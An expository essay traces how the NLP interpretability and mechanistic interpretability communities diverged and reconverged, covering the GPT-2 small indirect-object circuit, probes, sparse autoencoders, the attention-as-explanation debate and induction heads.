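# The Separation Between NLP Explainability and Mechanistic Interpretability

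## Who are the two groups, and what do they mean by explaining a language model?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. People design the network's training procedure but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out, they do not choose what it learns. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Training produces the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model, and nobody wrote the procedure they encode.

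Two research communities try to recover that procedure. The natural language processing (NLP) interpretability community grew up around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and BlackboxNLP, a workshop that first met in 2018. Some members of the mechanistic interpretability community came to the field through Circuits, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021 in which OpenAI researchers examined the inner workings of a network that classifies images, or through the work on language models that followed at the AI company Anthropic. Others came through programmes for newcomers to AI safety. For some years the two communities published in different places, but they now study the same kind of model, often with the same tools.

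Explaining a model can mean explaining why it made one particular decision or how it solves a whole class of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions and reserves the word "mechanistic" for the second. The distinction does not divide the two communities neatly, because NLP researchers were already tying grammar and meaning to particular layers and neurons when the Circuits researchers turned to language. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the split, describes the newer work on language models as a direct continuation of the older. But the newcomers had their own idea of a finished explanation. The Anthropic team compared its task to that of a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

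### One sentence inside GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a reader would. They worked mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and chose this task, called indirect object identification, because a short rule solves it: give the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Their model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, very few by present standards.

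The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads. A head looks back over the earlier positions in the sentence, gives each one a weight, and carries information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. Each layer also contains a feedforward network, which works on every position separately. Heads and feedforward networks add their outputs to the vector at each position and never overwrite it. Leaving aside some rescaling, this gives

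final vector = initial token vector + all head outputs + all feedforward outputs.

Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call all the numbers the network computes along the way its activations. At the last position, "to", the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities.

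Wang and colleagues measured the model's success by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though the right name's probability averaged 49%, since other words can also follow "to".

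### What the methods return

Input attribution gives each token in the sentence a score for its share in the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods. The simplest reports the size of the gradient of the output score with respect to a token's vector, which measures how fast the score would change if the vector changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the vector gives an estimate of the token's contribution. Another method deletes the token, runs the model again and records the fall in the output's probability. On the example sentence, a plain score for "Mary" would mix the reasons for expecting any name with the reasons for expecting this one. A contrastive version avoids this by taking the gradient of the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit. All of these methods score only the input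 tokens, so a researcher could learn from a high score on the second "John" that the word mattered, but not what the model did with it.

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, fitted what amounts to a linear probe on GPT-2 small, using the 768 numbers that enter layer 8, to predict whether the model was about to get one of these sentences wrong. The model failed on 61 of 300 sentences. Given one failed and one successful sentence, the probe would rank them correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore carry information about the coming failure, but a probe cannot show whether anything later in the network uses that information.

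To find out what the model uses, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they remove a part and measure how the output changes. The crudest method sets a head's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's usual average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". This removes the information about which name is the right answer but keeps the information that a name belongs there. Ablation can still mislead. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that normally supply the answer, previously inactive heads began supplying it instead.

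Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which limits the copied activation to chosen routes. For each head, they ran the original sentence, inserted the output that the head had produced on the three-name version, and let it reach the final scores without passing through any other head. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Replacing three of them sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing two others raised it, so those two had been weakening the model's preference for the right name. The three helpful heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, and a further test suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. In that test, the name appeared among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with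 less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three name mover heads.

A circuit is a claim built from many such experiments. The one Wang and colleagues describe contains 26 heads and runs in three steps. One group of heads detects, at the second "John", that this name has already appeared. Another group carries that signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name. The result is a diagram of a small part of the network that labels each component with its job. Researchers usually test such a diagram by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in theirs. They left the feedforward networks untouched throughout, and when they removed all of those after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

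Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this problem. It is a second network, trained to represent the activations using a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used on GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in the original activations, and a language model has written a label for each feature. For any sentence, the SAE returns a short list of labelled features and their strengths.

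On their 300 sentences, the feature that best separated failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys". The object being handed over was "the keys" in 45 of the sentences, and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. It should have risen if the model was failing because it took the keys for encryption keys and lost track of the names. They also drew new sets of sentences. Sentences with "the keys" remained difficult in all five sets they compared, but this feature ranked first in only one. The hundred most informative features together predicted failure no better than the raw activations had.

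The study is small and covers a single layer. It counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, which is a harsher test than comparing two names, and the model passed on 79.7% of the sentences. Even so, the ablation result indicates that, at least in that layer, the feature marked the difficult sentences without causing the errors.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical sense covers work that uncovers the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any work by the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

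A linear probe shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose two teams train the same probe on the same activations and publish the same accuracy. One team has published at ACL conferences throughout its career, and the other entered the field through an AI safety programme. The table applies the four meanings to both teams' papers and to two variations on the first team's paper.

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
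|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only, ACL team | no | yes | no | yes |
| Probe only, AI safety team | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Probe, then intervention on what it found, ACL team | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Test of inputs and outputs only, ACL team | no | no | no | yes |

The first two rows describe the same experiment. In the third row, the ACL team has done the causal work that the narrow technical sense requires, but its paper still does not count as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense.

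Researchers who use a technical definition still disagree about what it covers. Barez and colleagues require both engagement with a model's internals and a causal claim backed by intervention, so they count a plain probe as mechanistic only when someone uses its findings to alter the model. Sharkey and colleagues also say they use the word technically, but they include probes in the field while warning that probes detect correlations. Some researchers in causal interpretability are stricter still and require the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this standard would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular.

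### Telling the communities apart

In their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by the lead authors' backgrounds, regardless of the methods used. A paper belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the AI alignment circles around it. It belongs to the NLP interpretability community if its lead authors have close ties to interpretability research at the ACL.

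Insiders also drew the line largely by community. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, wrote in a 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct", and pointed to its culture and "research taste" rather than a definition. The guide listed activation patching as mechanistic, but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. That paper, on editing facts in language models, was not the first to use it. A definition based on method would not easily classify the technique and the paper differently. Sorting by people also lets us check in the papers whether the communities used different methods, which would be true by definition if method decided membership.

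Classifying papers by their lead authors is less reliable when researchers move between the groups or write together. Saphra, Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad all co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, and Elazar's and Sajjad's earlier studies of probes and neurons belong to the NLP side in Saphra's history of the two groups. The survey's first author, Fazl Barez, helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024. Looking only at lead authors would assign the whole survey to one group. The rule probably works best for papers written before the middle of 2023, when most mechanistic interpretability research still appeared on blogs and forums, and it has become less informative as the groups have published more joint papers.

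The label "mechanistic interpretability" now covers much more than reverse engineering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the organisers of the first academic workshop under that name welcomed work on model internals that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. (ICML and NeurIPS are large machine learning conferences.) For its second meeting, at NeurIPS, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) described the field as using networks' internal states to understand them, and promised to take an "expansive view" of what might help. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third meeting, reports that the second drew more than 600 people. It defines the subject as the study of how neural networks function, which probably describes every paper in BlackboxNLP's history. It also plans the programme around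 a debate between "ambitious" researchers, who still want the full reverse engineering, and "pragmatic" ones, who will settle for partial understanding that proves useful.

The ACL side has also adopted the term. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists mechanistic interpretability among its sixteen topics and defines it as reverse engineering. It lists decoding information from a model's representations, which is what a probe does, as a separate topic. On this point, BlackboxNLP now uses the term more strictly than the mechanistic interpretability workshop does.

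## How did two groups come to study the same models in different venues?

NLP researchers had been looking inside language models for about four years before anyone called such work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks back to 2016. Most of those networks were recurrent: they read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary of it as a vector of numbers. NLP researchers began training probes to find out what information this vector contained, such as whether the subject was singular or plural. The transformer, the kind of network GPT-2 is, arrived in 2017. Its designers built it for translation and parsing, but within two years transformers led the rankings on standard language tasks, and many more people wanted to know how they worked.

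Many interpretability researchers had struggled to find an audience before the first BlackboxNLP workshop met in November 2018, alongside EMNLP, one of the ACL's large conferences. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL meeting. In July 2020 the ACL added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main conference.

The NLP community formed before the mechanistic one. BlackboxNLP first met sixteen months before the first Circuits article appeared, and the early studies behind the workshop mostly concerned recurrent networks. Some later accounts blur this order. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the NLP community as forming alongside the mechanistic one, in response to the rise of large transformer models.

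### A word chosen against saliency maps

The online journal Distill published that first Circuits article in March 2020, and the series ran until April 2021. Chris Olah, who led the work at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". The article's aim was to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

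The term "mechanistic interpretability" made sense at a time when the typical machine learning problem was classifying images. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. By 2020, researchers had repeatedly questioned in print whether these maps could be trusted. Olah has confirmed more than once that he wanted a term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps.

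In vision, the two approaches did study different things. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". A saliency map might highlight the ears and muzzle, showing where the evidence was but not how the network used it. A circuit analysis would start from the neurons. One might respond to curves, and its weights would show which later neurons it feeds and how they combine curves into more complicated shapes. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are critical of much that followed, call this approach crucial and novel within computer vision.

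### From images to language

The success of GPT-3 and similar models drew many researchers from vision to language. Several members of the Circuits team moved to Anthropic, where in December 2021 they began a second series, Transformer Circuits, about language models. They kept their terminology, including the word "mechanistic", which had distinguished their work from saliency mapping in vision, but saliency mapping was not the dominant practice in language research.

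NLP researchers had occasionally borrowed saliency methods from vision, but they mostly studied the geometry of a model's vectors, its attention weights, its neurons and the information that probes could extract from its layers. By 2019 they had shown that some attention heads in BERT, a Google language model, followed grammatical relations, and other work that year found causal links between heads and syntax. They had also linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and social bias, and many of these studies checked their findings by intervening on the network. Most of this literature counts as mechanistic if the word means looking inside the model and not just at its inputs.

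In March 2022, the Anthropic team published a report on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B A B A, heads work together to find an earlier A and attend to the B that came after it, which lets the model predict B again. NLP researchers had already catalogued individual heads with predictable behavior, but the Anthropic team explained how pairs of heads interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that this excited the NLP community, though they still regard the team's goals and methods as a continuation of that community's work.

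Saphra and Wiegreffe are NLP interpretability researchers and took part in the history they describe. A member of the Circuits team might give more weight to the goal of recovering whole algorithms. Still, the publication dates support their main point. The label was first used for a new object of study in vision, but in language it was used for a new group of people studying a familiar object. The mechanistic interpretability community has even adopted gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that Olah's term was meant to set it apart from.

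Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn in by arguments that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a sense of social responsibility, curiosity and a wish to build better tools as common to both communities, but they attribute the concern with catastrophic risk to many on the mechanistic side in particular. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka overstate the agreement when they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe to say that AI safety was the two groups' shared goal.

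### What kept them apart

When mechanistic interpretability researchers still published mostly on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, they also talked in Discord and Slack groups and at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. Their findings rarely reached preprint servers or academic venues, so each group could misread the other's absence. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that people on the forums may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence for lack of interest, when many NLP researchers did not know about the discussion. Popular guides for newcomers made this worse, because their reading lists on language models often began in 2021 or 2022, and a student who relied on one could miss everything from the previous five years.

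Work published this way is also hard to find later. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 items from 2024. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) alone accepted 93 papers that July. Part of the gap comes from the search terms, since a paper can belong to the field without using either phrase. But the workshop published no proceedings, and research databases do not list forum posts, so anyone who searched only the usual academic sources would have missed much of the field.

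Some members of the AI alignment community opposed publication on principle because they feared that a better understanding of language models would help people build more dangerous ones. Others wanted more contact with academics. The fear would explain private groups and closed workshops fairly well, but it explains the forums poorly, since anyone can read them. It also didn't stop the community from turning towards conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 talk on the paper included a timeline that dates the first self-described mechanistic interpretability work at an academic conference to 2023, at ICLR, a large machine learning meeting. The study of "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small was part of this early conference work.

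For those who did want to publish, the ACL made its venues less attractive by limiting when authors could post preprints of papers they were submitting for anonymous review. Researchers used to posting results immediately would have had to plan around the ACL's calendar. Saphra and Wiegreffe name the policy as one reason mechanistic interpretability researchers stayed away from NLP venues, and report that the ACL had lifted the restriction by 2024. BlackboxNLP now accepts preprints regardless of when their authors posted them.

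The rule cannot have been the main cause of the separation, because it also applied to NLP researchers, who kept submitting. The mechanistic interpretability community also preferred general machine learning conferences. Its founders had worked on vision, and vision researchers had long treated those conferences as their own, whereas researchers there had regarded language as an application. When the community wanted a peer-reviewed meeting, it created new workshops at ICML and NeurIPS, even though BlackboxNLP already existed and its organizers wanted the community's papers.

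Recruitment probably did more than the ACL's rule to keep the groups separate, because it shaped what newcomers knew before they chose a venue. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been a main way into the field since 2021 for people without a background in machine learning. During its ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 2024, scholars worked on mechanistic interpretability alongside evaluations, AI governance and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check). Someone who entered the field this way learned about interpretability as a branch of AI safety, while an NLP student was more likely to learn about it alongside parsing and linguistics.

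Funding and social life also divided the two groups. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. At some elite universities, student societies discussed existential risk and interpretability over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

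In time the same resources, students and grants, began to draw the groups together, because they gave NLP researchers good reason to describe their work as mechanistic too. Saphra and Wiegreffe present this partly as a joke, but they mean it as an explanation of how the term came to cover the whole field. The label's spread may not be a sign of intellectual agreement, since a researcher can adopt the word without changing venue, method or reading list.

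### Where they meet now

Contact in academic venues began badly. In 2023, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, responded by inviting the newcomers to submit to ACL venues. That December, the workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and asked researchers from that community to take part. Neel Nanda conceded there that his colleagues were engaging more with machine learning conferences, but not with specialised NLP venues.

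The first academic workshop named for mechanistic interpretability took place the next year, at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Nanda announced it on the Alignment Forum, but some of its seven organisers came from outside the forums, including Mor Geva, a professor at Tel Aviv University whose studies of language models appear in the NLP literature, and Atticus Geiger, who works on causal methods. Saphra sat on the panel. In their introduction, the organisers acknowledged that much of the work took place in "relatively disparate circles", but they described the division as one between industry and academia and did not mention one between NLP and AI safety.

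The prizes also crossed community lines. Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024) reports that Xinting Huang, Madhur Panwar, Navin Goyal and Michael Hahn won second prize for InversionView, a method for reading information from a network's activations. A regional meeting also started that year. Its call, in NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024), invited researchers from universities and companies and particularly encouraged graduate students from the region to submit.

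Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their history at BlackboxNLP in Miami that November. In the paper they repeated the point Nanda had conceded, and on a slide they wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. But the pattern was already changing. Nanda or his Google DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote four of the 35 papers in the 2024 BlackboxNLP proceedings, the same volume that contains Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper.

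One of the four, *Copy Suppression*, studies a single attention head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. *Copy Suppression* attributes 76.9% of the head's effect to this behaviour and uses it to explain why earlier studies kept finding heads that favoured the wrong answer, as two heads did in the "Mary" and "John" circuit. Another of the four introduces Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A third presents a faster way of finding circuits.

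For the remaining paper, Nanda, Geiger, Curt Tigges and Oskar Hollinsworth collaborated to study how language models represent sentiment. They found that a single direction in a model's activations captured most of the difference between positive and negative text. When they removed it, accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The examples came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard NLP dataset, so the paper used interventions that were by then common to both communities on a problem that NLP researchers had studied for years.

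Saphra and Wiegreffe may have been right about attendance, since a paper in the proceedings does not prove that its authors came to the meeting. But their stronger claim, that engagement had not reached specialised NLP venues, was out of date by the time it was published, because several people had already taken part in both workshops.

| Person | Part in the ICML 2024 workshop | Part in BlackboxNLP |
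|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | organiser | 2023 panel, three papers in 2024 |
| Arthur Conmy | panellist | three papers in 2024 |
| Atticus Geiger | organiser and panellist | two papers in 2024 |
| Naomi Saphra | panellist | one paper in 2024 |

The exchange continued at the eighth meeting, held in Suzhou on 9 November 2025. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability first among their topics and gave one of the few oral slots to Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits made of learned features. Its first author, Michael Hanna, also reviewed papers for the workshop, and in 2024 the ICML organisers had cited his research as an example of progress in mechanistic interpretability. The programme included a shared task in which several teams worked on locating circuits.

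Even so, BlackboxNLP had not turned into a second mechanistic interpretability workshop. Only three of its 28 full papers mention circuits or sparse autoencoders in their titles. Others deal with Chinese classifiers (words placed between a number and a noun), ambiguous plurals or translating sentences into logic. Saphra and Wiegreffe had noted in 2024 that NLP researchers more often use linguistics and formal language theory to analyse models, while such topics were still a small but growing part of mechanistic interpretability. The workshop's titles fit this difference, though titles are a crude guide to methods.

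Judging by the published figures, the two workshops are comparable in size. BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions in 2025 and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts, a little over half. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop reports more than 140 submissions to its 2024 meeting, of which it accepted 93, or at most about two thirds. These figures come from different years and do not show how many people submitted to both workshops, but both are large enough that neither looks like a remnant absorbed by the other.

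The mechanistic workshop has also become established in general machine learning. ICML accepted it again for July 2026 in Seoul, despite unusually strong competition. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before. They judged around 70 good enough to run and then had to cut further, partly on their own scientific taste. Returning workshops had no guaranteed place, because the chairs sometimes preferred new organisers for the same topic.

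No formal rule now forces a research team to choose between the communities. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop publishes no proceedings, so in 2026 it welcomed unpublished work, work under review elsewhere and papers already accepted by the main ICML conference (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). BlackboxNLP publishes proceedings but also takes short abstracts of work that has appeared elsewhere. A team could in principle have presented a paper at the workshop in Seoul on 10 or 11 July 2026 and submitted it to BlackboxNLP by the 17 July deadline.

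The two groups remain most clearly separate in who organises their meetings. None of the ten people who organised BlackboxNLP between 2024 and 2026 was among the seven organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop or the two researchers named on the proposal for 2026. Organisers choose the topics, invited speakers and reviewers, so one community can host another's speakers and authors for a long time without sharing its standards.

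BlackboxNLP (2026) will meet in Budapest at the end of October, again alongside EMNLP. Besides its usual papers, it has invited attempts to reproduce well-known interpretability results. It also runs a Discord server. The mechanistic interpretability community once used channels like this for conversations that many NLP researchers did not know about.

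## What did each group accept as evidence for an explanation?

Much NLP research on explanation aimed to explain a single prediction to a person who had to rely on it. If a model reads a hospital discharge note and labels the patient diabetic, a doctor may want to know which words led to the label. Other NLP studies examined what a model had learned about language, such as whether its activations recorded the subject of a sentence. Neither kind of study had to recover the whole procedure the model used to get from input to output.

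The Circuits researchers who moved to Anthropic wanted to know the procedure a model follows, partly for safety reasons. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, hoped that knowing which internal structures produce a model's outputs would help researchers anticipate safety problems in more powerful models. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, partly because it makes the model's behaviour after a long text harder to foresee. Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour that has not yet occurred have no prediction to explain, so they need an account of the procedure that also holds for inputs nobody has tried.

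### Faithfulness and plausibility

For any of these purposes, the explanation has to be true of the model, and a convincing explanation may not be. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose developers add a second component to a model and train it on human-written justifications to explain each decision in a sentence. The sentences will sound like good reasons, but nothing ensures that they describe the computation behind the decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

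Asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, since raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers also cannot test it by checking whether users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and therefore treats pursuing it as an ethical issue.

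### The dispute over attention

NLP researchers had by then spent a year arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The models in question were mostly text classifiers, simpler than GPT-2. A recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. An attention layer gave each vector a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier worked from the weighted average:

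text vector = weight₁ × vector₁ + weight₂ × vector₂ + … + weightₙ × vectorₙ

Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their weights and presented the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) began by comparing attention with two other ways of ranking words, one using gradients and the other using the change in the prediction when they left a word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from the IMDb website, attention's agreement was 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, its agreement with the gradients was only about 0.1. The gradients and the leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

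The recurrent network probably caused much of the disagreement. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processed each word separately, agreement with the gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes information between words, so an attention weight on the vector at the word "waste" is also partly a weight on the rest of the review.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained models. In one negative review, the model put a heavy weight on "waste", but they found a different set of weights that stressed "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference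 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap, and they often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. Patients whom the model labelled diabetic were an exception. A few telltale words seem to decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

These experiments show that a picture of attention does not identify a single reason for a prediction. They don't show that the model could have produced the alternative weights itself, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that its attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. They also warned against treating gradients as ground truth and conceded that the many unimportant words in a text could have lowered the correlations.

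Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which was only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In their main models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, so this removed a good part of the document. Across four datasets, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision, while removing a random one did not, in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents. The reverse happened less often, so the weights carried some information. But in at least 84% of documents, neither removal changed the decision.

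Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. Removing the largest weights first often took more removals than following an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. They did not claim that gradients give the right ranking, and they cautioned that other forms of attention, including the kind transformers use, might behave differently.

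Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of rankings convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights independently of that component. They also ran a separate search for each text. The average IMDb review contains 179 tokens, so each search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, which made its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

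Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word in a text equal weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when a classifier makes no mistakes. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on the newsgroup posts, so at least that part of their evidence came from a task on which attention hardly mattered.

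Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. For patients without diabetes, attention varied widely between runs, which made the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found there less impressive. Attention stayed fairly stable on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Their most direct reply was to train a whole second model as an adversary. It had to match the first model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, so training minimised

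difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much a change in attention counts. One set of parameters now had to work for every text, and it still could. On IMDb, an adversary whose attention differed from the original by 0.405 on average had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Another adversary reached a difference of 0.615, not far from the maximum, and scored 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such results lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they considered the earlier search a large exaggeration.

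Finally, they tested whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They built a simpler model that processed each word without seeing its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment Treebank | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
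| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the original weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter. On both sets of film reviews, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The anaemia notes were an exception, perhaps because a few words usually indicate the answer and the adversary could not move its attention as far. These results don't show that attention is faithful, because weights can help a second model without revealing how the first one used them.

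Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's search depends on the assumption that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so a faithful method should explain those decisions similarly. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Under either assumption, one counterexample can refute a method, but confirming it would take an enormous number of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such a strict test, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

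Some later results fit that proposal. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that alternative attention weights were harder to find when the model was also trained to fill in hidden words. Whether attention explains a prediction therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, a condition missing from both famous titles.

### Induction heads

None of the three 2019 papers tested a transformer, in which many heads attend at once and pass information to one another. When the Anthropic team began to interpret these heads' attention patterns, it needed a way to show that a pattern mattered.

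Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise the attended token's logit. Because the sequence is random, a head cannot pass the test by relying on which tokens usually occur together.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used a narrow definition of induction heads to support a much broader hypothesis, that these heads carry out most in-context learning in large language models. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. During this change, a model tested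 on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

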